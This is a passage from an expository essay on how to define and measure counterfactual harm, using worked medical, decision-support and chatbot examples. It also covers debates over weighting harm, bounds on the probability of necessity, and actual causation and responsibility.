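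*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) measures harm as max(0, min(d, u′) − u), where u is the utility of the actual outcome, u′ is the utility of the better outcome and d is the default utility. If several alternatives qualify, the paper uses the one that gives the largest harm.

The choice of d can reverse a decision. Suppose a medicine keeps a patient stable, with a utility of 0.5, while surgery either cures the patient, with a utility of 1, or kills them, with a utility of 0. If d is 1, the medicine causes a harm of 0.5, and surgery causes less expected harm as long as the risk of death is below 50%. If the patient has grown used to living with the illness and d is 0.5, the medicine causes no harm, so it is less harmful than surgery with even a small risk of death.

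#### Preemption

The comparative account has trouble when something else would have caused the same damage. Beckers and colleagues imagine a military drone that bombs a refugee camp just before rebels would have killed everyone in it. The refugees would have died anyway, so on the simple comparative account the bombing did not harm them. Beckers and colleagues avoid this conclusion by holding fixed the fact that the rebels killed nobody. If the drone had not bombed the camp and the rebels had still killed nobody, the refugees would have lived.

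Richens and colleagues can reach the same verdict by measuring harm along only some causal paths. In their example, Alice robs Bob moments before Eve would have robbed him. They ask what Bob would have had if Alice had not robbed him but Eve had still acted as she did after Alice's robbery, which is a nested counterfactual. Beckers and colleagues object that the method doesn't specify which paths to use, so an analyst can choose the ones that give the desired result.

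Richens and colleagues reply that people's judgements do vary between cases with the same causal structure. In one case, Alice steals $1 from Bob and so prevents another thief from taking $2. In another, Alice shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death. Many people would say that Alice harmed Bob by stealing from him but not by shooting him. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, if Bob could expect to keep his money and his life, both actions are harms but neither is a strict harm.

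Holding facts fixed can also count too much as harm. Richens and colleagues describe an officer who decides not to rescue a drowning soldier. A sniper then shoots the soldier, and a second sniper would have shot him if the officer had attempted a rescue. If we hold fixed that the second sniper did not fire, the soldier would have survived a rescue, so the officer counts as having harmed him by staying on the bank. Richens and colleagues find this implausible, since the soldier would have died whatever the officer did. The additional condition for strict harm does not rule out this verdict, because the alternative was no worse than what happened.

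#### Failure to benefit

Suppose Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but few people would say that Batman harmed him. Both sides explain this with a default. For Richens and colleagues, the default action is not giving the clubs, and for Beckers and colleagues, the default utility is what Robin has without them. Both allow for exceptions. If Robin had been Batman's caddy for years and received new clubs every season, Beckers and colleagues would raise the default and conclude that Batman harmed him. Similarly, a customer who leaves no tip may harm a waiter in the United States but not in a European country where waiters do not expect one.

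A default utility, however, belongs to the person affected, so it applies to everyone who affects them. Richens and colleagues show why this matters with a variation on the golf clubs example. Eve plans to rob Bob but would not dare if he were holding a club, and Alice, who doesn't know about the plan, keeps her clubs. For Eve's robbery to count as harm, the default must be that nobody robs Bob. But then Alice also harmed him, because he would have avoided the robbery if she had given him a club. If each person instead has a default action, Eve's is not to rob Bob and Alice's is not to give him a club, so only Eve does harm. This seems to be an advantage for evaluators who must divide responsibility between an AI system and other people.

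#### The choice of default

Measuring harm against a default action raises difficulties of its own. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who prescribes the recommended medicine to a patient, who then has a rare and severe allergic reaction. If the default is to follow the guidelines, the doctor took the default action and so did no harm. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a point of comparison and need not be what the doctor ought to have done. Someone who asks whether the medicine harmed this patient probably wants a comparison with no treatment.

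The two sides also disagree about the two treatments. Beckers and colleagues take being cured as the default utility and consider every available alternative. Of the 20% of patients who die after treatment 1, four in five would have survived with treatment 2, so on their account treatment 1 harms 16% of patients. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients and harms all of them, including those whom the disease would have killed anyway. The same reasoning implies that treating nobody harms 46%, since 50% die untreated and only 8% of those would have died whichever treatment they received.

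| Option | Survival | Harmed, compared with no treatment (Richens and colleagues) | Harmed, with cure as the default (Beckers and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0% | 46% |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 10% | 20% |

Beckers and colleagues object that if no treatment is the default, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody, and so looks better than one that uses treatment 2. This is true if the hospital only wants to minimise harm, but with the harm-penalised objective it would prefer no treatment to treatment 2 only if its harm aversion were above 3. Richens and colleagues object in turn that medical researchers normally measure a drug's harms against a placebo. Such researchers would describe treatment 1 as less effective than treatment 2 for some patients, not as harmful to them.

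The definition of Beckers and colleagues also requires more counterfactual knowledge. Calculating the 10% in the table requires knowing how patients' outcomes with treatment 2 correlate with their outcomes without treatment. Calculating the 16% also requires knowing how their outcomes with the two treatments correlate. Without that knowledge, the share who die after treatment 1 but would have survived treatment 2 could be anything from 0 to 20%. Deciding whether harm occurred can also take a very long time when a model has many variables. Beckers and colleagues expect most practical models to be small, but Richens and colleagues point out that even their drug-dose model has continuous doses and outcomes, which makes it impossible to check every possibility.

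The available actions matter as well as the default. Beckers and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that swerves into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car, injuring its passenger, Bob. If the only alternative was to hit the stationary car, which would have injured him more severely, the swerve was a harm but not a strict harm. Bob claims that he could have avoided both obstacles if the car had alerted him. If he is right and alerting him was an option, the car strictly harmed him. The definition shows that the dispute is about what the car could have done, but does not settle it.

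Comparing actions in pairs, without a fixed default, can lead to a cycle. Sawant and Stensrud give an example with three tuberculosis treatments in which B is less harmful than A, and C is less harmful than B, but C is more harmful than A. Such a cycle can arise if one measures harm by the number of people who end up worse off. Suppose a third of patients do best with A, next best with C and worst with B. For another third the order is C, B, A, and for the rest it is B, A, C. Switching everyone from A to B makes a third of them worse off, as does switching from B to C, but switching from A to C makes two thirds worse off.

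### Limiting harm from decision support

Evaluators need a way to estimate harm without a complete causal model. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) provides one for systems that help people classify things. The system shows an expert a short list of possible answers, called a prediction set, and the expert must choose from it. Such lists can make experts more accurate on average, but a list causes harm when an expert who would have been right without it is wrong with it.

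Because experts must choose from the list, an expert who would be right alone is certain to be wrong if the list omits the correct answer. If the list includes the correct answer, the expert might still choose wrongly. Straitouri and colleagues offer two assumptions about this uncertain case, both based on the idea that a shorter list makes the task easier.

Counterfactual monotonicity is the assumption that any expert who would choose correctly from a longer list would also choose correctly from a shorter one that still contains the right answer. Under this assumption, the system harms an expert only when its list omits an answer the expert would have got right without it. An evaluator can estimate how often this happens before deploying the system, by asking experts to work without it and checking whether its lists contain their correct answers. But no experiment can verify the assumption,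 because it compares the same expert's choices under two conditions.

Interventional monotonicity is weaker. It requires only that shortening the list does not lower the experts' success rate on a given kind of case, which can be tested by experiment. It implies that when the list contains the right answer, experts using it are wrong no more often than they would be alone. That gives an upper bound on the harm. For example, if in 2% of cases experts are right alone but the list omits the answer, and in 18% they are wrong alone but the list includes it, the system causes harm in between 2% and 20% of cases. Straitouri and colleagues found that the gap between the lower and upper bounds was often large in their data.

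The method finds list lengths that keep the average harm below a chosen limit. Under the stronger assumption, it counts the past cases in which a list would have done harm, adds one, and divides by the number of cases plus one. A setting is acceptable if the result is below the limit. Longer lists are safer because they omit fewer correct answers.

Straitouri and colleagues tested the method on two sets of human judgements about distorted photographs, with 16 possible labels. In one set, 145 people made about 32,000 predictions alone. In the other, 2,751 people made about 194,000 predictions by choosing from lists of labels. Every system that restricted people's choices caused some harm, but the method usually kept it below limits of 1% and 5%. There was a trade-off between harm and accuracy, and in the tests with unaided predictions the most accurate systems exceeded the 1% limit. But the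 main experiments assumed counterfactual monotonicity, so they could not detect harm from lists that included the right answer. They also treated all mistakes as equally bad, which would be unrealistic in medicine.

*When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) accounts for unequal stakes by assigning utilities to combinations of what a clinician decides with an AI system and what they would have decided without it. In its illustrative figures, finding a cancer that the clinician would otherwise have missed is worth 5, and missing one that they would otherwise have found is worth −30. The large penalty reflects what a later review might conclude about a clinician who deferred to the AI. Suppose one system leads clinicians to find six cancers they would have missed and to miss one they would have found, while another leads them to find five and miss none. Both systems increase the number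 of cancers found by five, but with these values the first is worth 0 and the second 25. A hospital would need to know the joint distribution of decisions with and without the AI to tell the two systems apart.

Work on language models has so far mostly measured harm in ways that avoid this problem. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a safety benchmark for medical advice, found that even leading models made harmful errors at "nontrivial rates". Its randomised study found that AI assistance significantly improved generalist doctors' treatment plans for specialist-level cases, as scored against a rubric. This is a second-rung result, so it doesn't show how many individual plans the AI made worse. *First, do NOHARM* also points out that keeping the status quo can do harm, which is a reason not to automatically treat care without AI as a harmless default.

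*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) extends harm control to conversations in which a person and an AI system revise their answers over several rounds. Its rule against "counterfactual harm" limits how often the AI omits the correct answer when the person's latest list of candidates already contains it. In tests with crowdworkers and with users simulated by language models, enforcing the rule predictably improved people's final decisions. Despite its name, the rule does not require counterfactual knowledge. An evaluator who knows the correct answer can identify violations from the transcript, without working out what the person would have decided alone.

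## Whether decisions about harm need counterfactuals

Experiments rarely provide the knowledge needed to measure harm to individuals, so it matters whether good decisions require that measurement. Statisticians have argued about this mainly with medical examples, in which a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient.

Mueller and Pearl (2022) argue in *Personalized Decision Making* that a good decision for one person depends on that person's own treatment effect, Y(1) − Y(0), not only on the average effect among similar people. They imagine a trial of a drug that temporarily relieves pain, in which 10% of patients die with the drug and 10% die without it. The drug may not affect anyone's survival, or it may save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. Mueller and Pearl say that everyone would find the drug safe and desirable if it never affects survival, but that if it saves some patients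 and kills others, it would scare away those who can bear their pain and give hope to those who can't.

Dawid and Senn call this approach "dangerously misguided". Their own rule is to choose the option with the best expected outcome, given what the doctor knows about the patient. If the outcome is survival, the doctor should treat whenever treatment raises the patient's chance of surviving. If the drug is scarce, the doctor should give it first to the patients whose chances it raises most. No other rule that uses the same information saves more people. By this rule, a patient should take the painkiller in both of Mueller and Pearl's cases, because the risk of death is 10% with or without it.

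Dawid and Senn add that a patient's pair of potential outcomes is like any other characteristic the doctor can't observe. The doctor has to average the treatment's effect over it, which gives the difference between the two survival rates. This argument assumes that the value of an outcome depends only on what happens to the patient. If a death the treatment caused is worse than a death it failed to prevent, the average also depends on h, the share of patients harmed. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether these two kinds of death should count differently.

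### One drug with opposite effects

Mueller and Pearl's main example is an invented drug for a deadly disease. In a trial, 49% of men survive with the drug and 21% without it, a difference of 28 percentage points. The results for women are practically identical. In a survey of patients who choose for themselves, 70% of each sex take the drug. Among men, 70% of those who take it survive, as do 70% of those who decline it. Among women, 27% of those who take it survive, compared with 70% of those who decline it.

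Tian and Pearl's bounds, applied to the trial and survey together, give exact answers here. The drug saves 28% of women and kills none, but it saves 49% of men and kills 21%. Mueller and Pearl conclude that women should take it without hesitation, while men face a real decision.

Men who take the drug and survive make up 49% of all men (70% × 70%). According to the trial, 49% is also the share who would survive if every man took it, so none of the men who decline it would survive with it. Men who decline the drug and survive make up 21% of all men (30% × 70%), which is also the share who would survive if no man took it, so none of the men who take it would survive without it.

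| Men who | Share of men | Survival with drug | Survival without drug | Effect on mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| would choose the drug | 70% | 70% | 0% | −70 points |
| would decline it | 30% | 0% | 70% | +70 points |
| All men | 100% | 49% | 21% | −28 points |

In their rejoinder, Sarvet and Stensrud use this split to answer Mueller and Pearl. The table contains only averages within groups, so it stays on the second rung under Wu and Wang's convention, but it shows the harm as clearly as the counterfactual calculation does, and it also shows which men to treat. If a doctor asks each man what he would choose and follows his answer, 70% survive, compared with 49% if the doctor treats everyone. Mueller and Pearl calculate the same 70% for a future in which researchers have found a marker for the men the drug would kill, but in this example the men's choices already serve as that marker.

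Sarvet and Stensrud prove that the agreement is general. Their Proposition 1 assumes that the trial and the survey describe the same population. Under that assumption, one can prove from the combined data that a treatment harms someone exactly when one can prove from them that it worsens the average outcome in at least one of two groups, the people who would choose it and the people who would decline it. If the combined data also determine the exact share of people harmed, and that share is above zero, then in each group the treatment either harms no one or benefits no one. A doctor who knows a patient's preference would then have an easy decision, whatever weight the doctor gives to harm.

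Proposition 1 concerns whether the data reveal any harm, not how much. The two treatments from the previous section both raise survival from 50% to 80%. With only the trial data, neither kind of analysis detects harm from either, although treatment 2 kills 10% of patients. An average effect can also understate harm that the data do reveal. Among the earlier mild cases, treatment lowers survival by only 5 percentage points but may harm 15% of patients.

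The size of the harm is useful even to someone who cares only about survival. If doctors could identify everyone a treatment would kill and withhold it from only those people, survival would rise by h. It would reach 90% with treatment 2 and stay at 80% with treatment 1. Mueller and Pearl make this point about their drug, whose average effect of 28 points doesn't show how much better doctors could do with it. This seems to me their best argument, though it is a reason to look for markers that identify these people and doesn't help a doctor decide what to do before anyone finds them.

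### The cost of giving harm extra weight

Suppose a hospital counts each death a treatment causes as five times as bad as one it fails to prevent. Treatment 2 saves 40% of patients and kills 10%, so it scores 40 − 5 × 10 = −10. The hospital refuses it, and 50% of patients survive instead of 80%. Dawid and Senn make the same calculation for the men in Mueller and Pearl's example, with harm weighted three to one. If the doctor doesn't know what each man would choose, the score is 49 − 3 × 21 = −14. The doctor therefore gives no man the drug, and 21% survive instead of 49%, a result Dawid and Senn find hard to regard as ethical.

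Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2023) use ethical arguments to justify such weights in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*. In the trolley problem, a driver can steer a runaway trolley away from five people and into one. People who think he should not steer it into the one usually believe that killing is worse than letting die. The doctor's traditional duty to "do no harm" seems to express a similar view. Consent is another reason, because some patients may accept the risk of dying from their disease but not from a treatment. A doctor who ignores this overrides their wishes about their own bodies.

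The same considerations can also count against extra weight. As far as anyone can tell beforehand, Treatment 2 raises every patient's chance of survival from 50% to 80%, so a patient who mainly wants to live would consent to it. The comparison with the trolley is also imperfect, because the person on the other track was in no danger until the driver turned, whereas all the patients have the disease and nobody knows whom the treatment will kill.

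Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, question how Ben-Michael and colleagues interpret the doctor's duty not to harm. They draw on the medical ethicists Beauchamp and Childress, for whom this duty includes a duty not to impose risks of harm. When outcomes are uncertain, a doctor breaches that duty by departing from a standard of due care, and the standard is often based on trials that compare average outcomes. A doctor who prescribes a new treatment that is as good on average as the old one meets such a standard, even if the new treatment kills some patients whom the old one would have saved.

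Sarvet and Stensrud also point out that a doctor saves a life either by withholding a drug from someone it would kill or by giving it to someone it would save. Counting the two differently requires treating one option as "doing" something and the other as the default. That is natural when the alternative is no treatment, but when doctors are choosing between two drugs, changing which drug is the default changes which deaths get the extra weight.

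Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, give an example in which giving harm extra weight leads to an absurd choice. A player must fire one of two guns at himself after spinning the cylinder. Each gun holds one bullet, but one has six chambers and the other has seven. Of 42 players, the six-chamber gun would kill seven on average and the seven-chamber gun would kill six. If the two spins are independent, switching from the six-chamber gun to the seven-chamber gun would on average save six of the 42 players and kill five who would otherwise have lived. Anyone who takes the six-chamber gun as the default and weights harm more than 1.2 times as heavily as benefit would therefore choose the deadlier gun.

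*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) replies by applying the same numbers to a judge's decision about people who have been arrested. About 83% would avoid rearrest if released, and about 86% would under cash bail. Choosing release does not look absurd here. But cash bail is a burden in itself, and a judge who counted that burden against it could reach the same decision without giving harm extra weight. The paper also shows that unequal weights can explain the Allais paradox, a common pattern of choices between gambles that violates standard expected utility theory. That is evidence about how people choose, but it doesn't settle how a hospital should choose for them. Giving harm extra weight seems easier to defend when the weight comes from the patient than when the hospital imposes it.

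### Deciding when harm has only bounds

Someone who does give harm extra weight usually has to decide without knowing h. For both treatments in the previous section, the share who benefit is 0.3 + h, because the average effect is 0.3. With harm weighted five to one, the score is

(0.3 + h) − 5h = 0.3 − 4h.

The score is positive if h is below 7.5% and negative if it is above. The trial shows only that h is between 0 and 20%, so the score could be anywhere from 0.3 to −0.5. One cautious rule is to treat only if the lowest possible score is above zero. A hospital that follows this rule would refuse treatment 2, but it would also refuse treatment 1, which harms nobody, because the two trials gave the same results.

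Minimax regret is a less cautious rule. The regret of a decision is how much worse it is than the best decision for the true value of h, and the hospital chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. With harm weighted three to one, the largest regret is 10 points for treating (if h is 20%) and 30 for refusing (if h is 0), so the hospital treats. At five to one, the largest regrets are 50 and 30, so it refuses.

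| Weight on harm | Score if h = 0% | Score if h = 10% | Score if h = 20% | Lowest-score rule | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 20 | 10 | treat | treat |
| 3 | 30 | 10 | −10 | refuse | treat |
| 5 | 30 | −10 | −50 | refuse | refuse |

Treating a random share of patients can reduce the largest regret further. At five to one, treating 37.5% of them would lower it from 30 points to about 19, although a hospital might find it hard to justify a lottery among identical patients.

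The lowest-score rule also has a hidden baseline, because it measures the possible loss against treating nobody. If the hospital keeps the same data, weights and caution but measures the loss against treating everybody, then treating everybody loses nothing by definition, while refusing could lose 30 points. The hospital would then treat everybody.

No such rule is needed when the weights make h cancel out. In the simplest case, benefit and harm have equal weights and the score is the average effect. Sarvet and Stensrud describe a more general condition, which Li and Pearl call "gain equality". It holds when the value of treating a person whom the treatment would save, plus the value of treating one whom it would kill, equals the value of treating one who would live either way plus the value of treating one who would die either way. A trial is then enough to make the decision.

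### Learning a treatment rule from data

Ben-Michael and colleagues extend this reasoning to rules that treat some kinds of patient and not others. For patients with characteristics x, the advantage of treating is

g × τ(x) − (l − g) × h(x) − c,

where τ(x) is the average effect on survival, h(x) is the share harmed, c is the cost of treatment, and g and l are the weights on benefit and harm. The data identify everything except h(x), which has the same bounds as before within each group. Ben-Michael and colleagues replace h(x) with whichever bound gives the worst result, and then search for the rule with the smallest worst-case loss. They measure the loss against treating nobody, against treating everybody, or against the best decision for each patient, which gives minimax regret.

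The resulting rules depend only on survival rates with and without treatment, so an evaluator can learn them from second-rung data even though the goal is third-rung. The rules limit the loss from missing counterfactual knowledge, but they can't replace that knowledge. In simulations with unequal weights, regret fell as the sample grew and then levelled off above zero.

The paper's empirical example is right heart catheterisation, a diagnostic procedure in which doctors insert a catheter into the artery that leads to the lungs. The data cover 5,735 intensive-care patients, 2,184 of whom had the procedure. Doctors decided who received it, so the analysis assumes that the recorded patient characteristics account for any other differences between the groups that affect survival. On that assumption, the procedure raised 30-day mortality by an average of 4.5 percentage points (standard error 1.2).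 It may still have helped some patients, since it can lead to life-saving treatment.

Ben-Michael and colleagues varied the weight on harm from half to twice the weight on benefit. In one analysis, they considered only rules based on a patient's predicted chance of surviving two months and whether the patient had a do-not-resuscitate order. With equal weights, the learned rule gave the procedure to patients without an order whose predicted chance was below 50%, and to nobody with an order. With harm at half the weight of benefit, the learned rule depended heavily on the choice of baseline. Measuring loss against treating everybody produced a rule that treated almost all patients without an order and most patients with one, even where the procedure lowered survival on average. The minimax regret rule still treated nobody with an order.

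A second analysis used more clinical variables and calculated how many patients each rule might harm or deny a benefit. Using the procedure on almost everybody could harm up to 30% of patients, while using it on almost nobody could deny a benefit to up to 25%. The rule with equal weights had lower expected mortality than either extreme, but it could still harm up to 6% of patients and deny a benefit to more than 18%.

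#### Limiting the share harmed

A decision maker can instead cap the share of people harmed. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe a version of the problem where the decision maker keeps harm below this cap while leaving as few people as possible without a treatment that would help them. A second limit can restrict how many people receive the treatment. They show that a cap on harm corresponds to some ratio of the weights on harm and benefit. A hospital may find it easier to state a cap than a ratio, since a cap refers to a number of patients.

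Because h is unknown, a cautious hospital has to apply the cap to the upper bound of h. Suppose the cap is 5% of all patients. In the earlier example with mild and severe cases, treating everyone might harm up to 12.5%, which is over the cap. Treating only the severe cases, who are half of the patients, would harm at most 5%. It would also raise overall survival from 80% to 82.5%, because the treatment makes mild cases worse on average. Knowing which cases are severe therefore lets the hospital reduce both harm and deaths.

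A cap of zero is much harder to meet. To be certain of harming nobody, a hospital could treat only groups in which everyone dies without the treatment or everyone survives with it, so it would have to withhold most treatments.

### Counterfactuals in an indeterministic world

Dawid and Senn also doubt that h refers to anything real. For a patient to have two potential outcomes before the doctor decides, something must already settle what would happen under each option. They argue this makes sense only if the present state of the universe and the laws of physics determine the future. Even then, it's hard to account for a doctor who is free to choose, or for events that affect the patient after treatment. If chance plays a part, there may be no fact about whether a patient who died after treatment would have lived without it.

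Gelman and Mikhaeil respond to this problem by treating each potential outcome as a probability. In their game, the spin of the cylinder is part of the treatment, and no characteristic of the player predicts it. Before the spin, every player has a 5/6 chance of surviving with the six-chamber gun and a 6/7 chance with the seven-chamber gun. By this measure the seven-chamber gun harms nobody, so giving extra weight to harm no longer favours the deadlier six-chamber gun. This solution helps less with treatment 2, because a patient's allergy determines the outcome before the doctor gives the drug.

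In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers (2025) looks for a compromise between Pearl and Dawid. Pearl assumes that one can turn any probabilistic causal model into a deterministic one by adding hidden variables that represent how each unit would respond to each option. Beckers argues that such variables sometimes correspond to nothing in the world.

A dial illustrates his argument. Suppose a dial has 100 settings, each of which fixes a number from 1 to 100, and no finer description of the dial exists. A model records only whether the dial is at setting 1. If it is, the model predicts the number with certainty; otherwise it gives only probabilities. Making the model deterministic would require adding a variable that can take different values no matter what the model already records, but when the dial is at setting 1, nothing else can vary. Recording the exact setting would avoid the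 problem, but Beckers replies that nobody has a general criterion for choosing the right variables in advance.

Beckers concludes that some accurate models are irreducibly probabilistic, and he gives a way to calculate counterfactuals in them. The model must be causally complete, meaning it contains every cause of each outcome, so that any remaining variation is due to chance. It must also satisfy the Markov condition, which here requires variables to be statistically independent once their causes are known, except where one affects another. Beckers treats the potential outcomes in such a model as independent. In his view, any dependence between an outcome that occurred and one that never did would have no basis in reality.

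Third-rung probabilities can then be calculated from second-rung ones. Suppose that only treatment and pure chance affect survival in the trial where 50% survive without treatment and 80% survive with it. A treated patient who survived would have had a 50% chance of dying without treatment, the same as anyone else, and the share harmed is 10%, as calculated earlier under independence. Beckers proves that his method gives the same results as one that Galhotra and Halpern published in 2024. He also notes that Dawid himself suggested the independence assumption in 2000, as did Robins and Greenland in a reply to him.

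If Beckers is right, counterfactual harm can have a definite meaning without determinism. That does not show that harm deserves extra weight, because the roulette calculation already assumed independent outcomes and still led to choosing the deadlier gun.

#### When the model leaves out a cause

Medical models rarely include every cause. Assuming that a patient's outcomes with and without treatment are independent implies that each treatment in the previous section harms 10% of patients, which is correct for treatment 2 but not for treatment 1. Patients robust enough to survive without treatment 1 also survive with it, so a model without robustness is missing a cause that links the two outcomes.

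In Mueller and Pearl's drug example, if we assume independence and use only the trial data, we estimate that the drug harms about 11% of both men and women (21% × 51%). The combined data show that it actually harms 21% of men and no women. The estimates are wrong because the model omits whatever led patients to choose or decline the drug. If we add their choices to the model, the same method gives the correct answer for both sexes, because the outcome of at least one option is then certain in every group.

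People can make a similar mistake without mentioning independence. *On Causal Inferences for Personalized Medicine* criticises the "D-value", which Demidenko recommended in 2016. The D-value is the probability that a randomly chosen treated person has a higher outcome than a randomly chosen untreated one. Reading it as a patient's chance of benefiting confuses a comparison between two people with a comparison between two outcomes for the same person. Suppose a treatment raises everyone's score by one point, and scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. The treatment benefits everyone, but the D-value is only about 53%.

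Beckers accepts that completeness is often hard to establish. He expects his method to be most useful for systems that people have built, such as manufacturing processes and computer programs, and he has applied it to language models. An evaluator who wants to know whether a chatbot harms its users faces a harder problem. In the earlier example, 1% of people have a mental health crisis without the chatbot and 1.5% have one with it. If the two outcomes were independent, 99% of the users who had a crisis would have avoided it without the chatbot. The trial shows only that at least a third of them would have. If some people are vulnerable with or without the chatbot, the true figure could be much closer to a third. A complete model of the chatbot would not correct the 99% estimate, because the missing causes are in the users.

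## Responsibility and blame

When people say that an AI system or its developer is responsible for a bad outcome, they may mean that an action caused it, that the action played a large part in it, or that someone deserves blame for it, given what they believed at the time. A doctor may cause a patient's death by giving the treatment that every available study recommended, yet deserve no blame. Establishing that an action caused an outcome, or how large a part it played, requires counterfactual knowledge. On one definition, judging blame requires mostly knowledge of interventions, so an evaluator can sometimes assess blame even when nobody can establish causation.

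### But-for causation

Lawyers usually begin with the but-for test, under which an action caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened but for the action. Tian and Pearl express the test as a probability, the "probability of necessity":

PN = P(Y(0) = 0 | A = 1, Y = 1).

Here A = 1 means the person was exposed to something, such as a chatbot, and Y = 1 means the bad outcome happened, though in earlier examples 1 stood for survival. PN is the probability that someone who was exposed and had the bad outcome would have avoided it without the exposure. For anyone exposed, Y equals Y(1), so the formula combines Y(1) and Y(0) in one person. Wu and Wang therefore place PN on the third rung.

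The previous section ended with an example of this quantity, in which a trial showed only that at least a third of the users who had a crisis would have avoided it without the chatbot. In general, let p₁ be the risk with exposure and p₀ the risk without it, measured in a randomised trial or in groups that are otherwise alike. Then

max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁.

When the outcome is rare, the upper bound on the probability of necessity (PN) is 100%, so only the lower bound is informative. Civil courts ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true, which here means a PN above 50%.

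| Risk with exposure | Risk without exposure | PN | Was exposure more likely than not the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 33% to 100% | Undecided |
| 5 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 60% to 100% | Yes |

The lower bound is above 50% whenever exposure more than doubles the risk. Tian and Pearl report that courts have often used this doubling as a criterion for legal responsibility, and they call the practice conservative. A claimant who can't show a doubled risk may still be right that the exposure caused the harm.

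The first row of the table shows why. Three in every 1,000 people have a crisis with the chatbot, and two have one without it. If the chatbot never prevents a crisis, it causes one of the three, and PN is 33%. If it prevents one crisis per 1,000 people, it must cause two, and PN is 67%. If it prevents two, it causes all three, and PN is 100%. So if the two overall risks are not in dispute, a company's argument that its chatbot saves some people from a crisis implies that the chatbot is more likely to have caused any particular user's crisis.

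#### People who chose the exposure

The bounds above don't apply directly to people who decided for themselves whether to use a product. For them, neither a trial alone nor usage records alone can rule out any value of PN between 0 and 100%, but combining the two can narrow the range considerably.

Tian and Pearl illustrate this with an invented lawsuit over the death of Mr. A, who had chosen to take a painkiller. In a trial, 16 of 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 of 1,000 died without it. In records of patients who chose for themselves, 2 of the 1,000 who took the drug died, as did 28 of the 1,000 who didn't. The manufacturer says the trial shows only a minor increase in deaths. If Mr. A had been a randomly chosen patient, the trial results would imply a PN of at least 12.5%.

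But the trial also implies that 1.4% of all patients would die without the drug. In the records, patients who declined the drug and died account for all of that 1.4% (28 of 2,000 patients). So nobody who chose the drug would have died without it, and the probability that the drug killed Mr. A is 100%.

Tian and Pearl say that they contrived these numbers. If one more of the 1,000 untreated patients in the trial had died, the same calculation would have given a range of 0 to 100% instead of certainty. A court should therefore see the sampling error before it relies on such a result. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows how knowledge of which variables affect which can narrow the range, even if the causal diagram is incomplete.

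### Actual causation

The but-for test gives the wrong answer in some cases, such as when an outcome has two sufficient causes, even to someone who knows every counterfactual. For example, an arsonist drops a match in a dry forest just as lightning strikes, and either alone would have burned the forest down. The forest would still have burned if only the match or only the lightning had been absent, so by the but-for test neither caused the fire.

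In a standard example of preemption, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, yet it seems obvious that her throw broke it.

Halpern and Pearl proposed a definition of actual causation to deal with these cases, and they later revised it. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives a simpler version. An action is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

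1. The action and the outcome both happened.
2. For some alternative to the action, and some set of other facts, the outcome would not have happened if the agent had taken the alternative while those facts stayed as they actually were.
3. The cause contains nothing superfluous. (Otherwise "Suzy threw and sneezed" would count as a cause.)

If the set of facts in the second condition is empty, the condition is the but-for test, so every but-for cause is also an actual cause.

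To apply the definition to the bottle, we need a model that records whose rock hit. Suzy's rock hits if she throws. Billy's rock hits if he throws and Suzy's doesn't hit. The bottle shatters if either rock hits.

| Scenario | Suzy throws | Billy throws | Suzy's rock hits | Billy's rock hits | Bottle shatters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Suzy doesn't throw | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
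| Suzy doesn't throw, and Billy's rock still doesn't hit | No | Yes | No | No (held fixed) | No |
| Billy doesn't throw | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The second row is the but-for test, which Suzy's throw fails. In the third row, we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. The bottle then survives if Suzy doesn't throw, so her throw is an actual cause. Billy's throw isn't one, because Suzy's rock still hits without it, whichever other facts we hold fixed at their actual values.

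In the forest fire, the match is not decisive, whichever facts we hold fixed. Halpern's 2015 definition therefore treats the match and the lightning together as the cause, and each as "part of a cause". The earlier versions called each one a cause because they allowed us to imagine that the other had not happened. Legal theorists use Wright's NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. The match passes because it was sufficient by itself. Halpern (2014) compares this test with the structural definition in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*.

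#### Dependence on the model

The choice of variables can change which events count as causes. Suppose we add a variable to the forest fire model that records whether the match started a fire without any lightning. It didn't, because there was lightning. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the lightning, the forest survives, so the lightning becomes a cause by itself and the match is no longer even part of a cause. Halpern considers this a feature, since adding the variable shows that the modeller cares about whether lightning was responsible. In a dispute, however, the arsonist's lawyer would have an interest in proposing that model. Halpern also says he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition of causation is the right one, and that the best one can do is show that a definition is useful.

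Actual causation requires more knowledge than the probability of necessity (PN) does. PN depends only on the joint distribution of the two potential outcomes. To apply Halpern's definition of actual causation, an evaluator must know how each intermediate variable depends on the others and what values those variables took in the case at hand.

### Degree of responsibility

Actual causation is all or nothing. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, the original definition makes each of the 11 voters a cause of the victory, just as it does for each of the six in a 6–5 win. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a measure that separates these cases. An action's degree of responsibility is

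1 / (k + 1),

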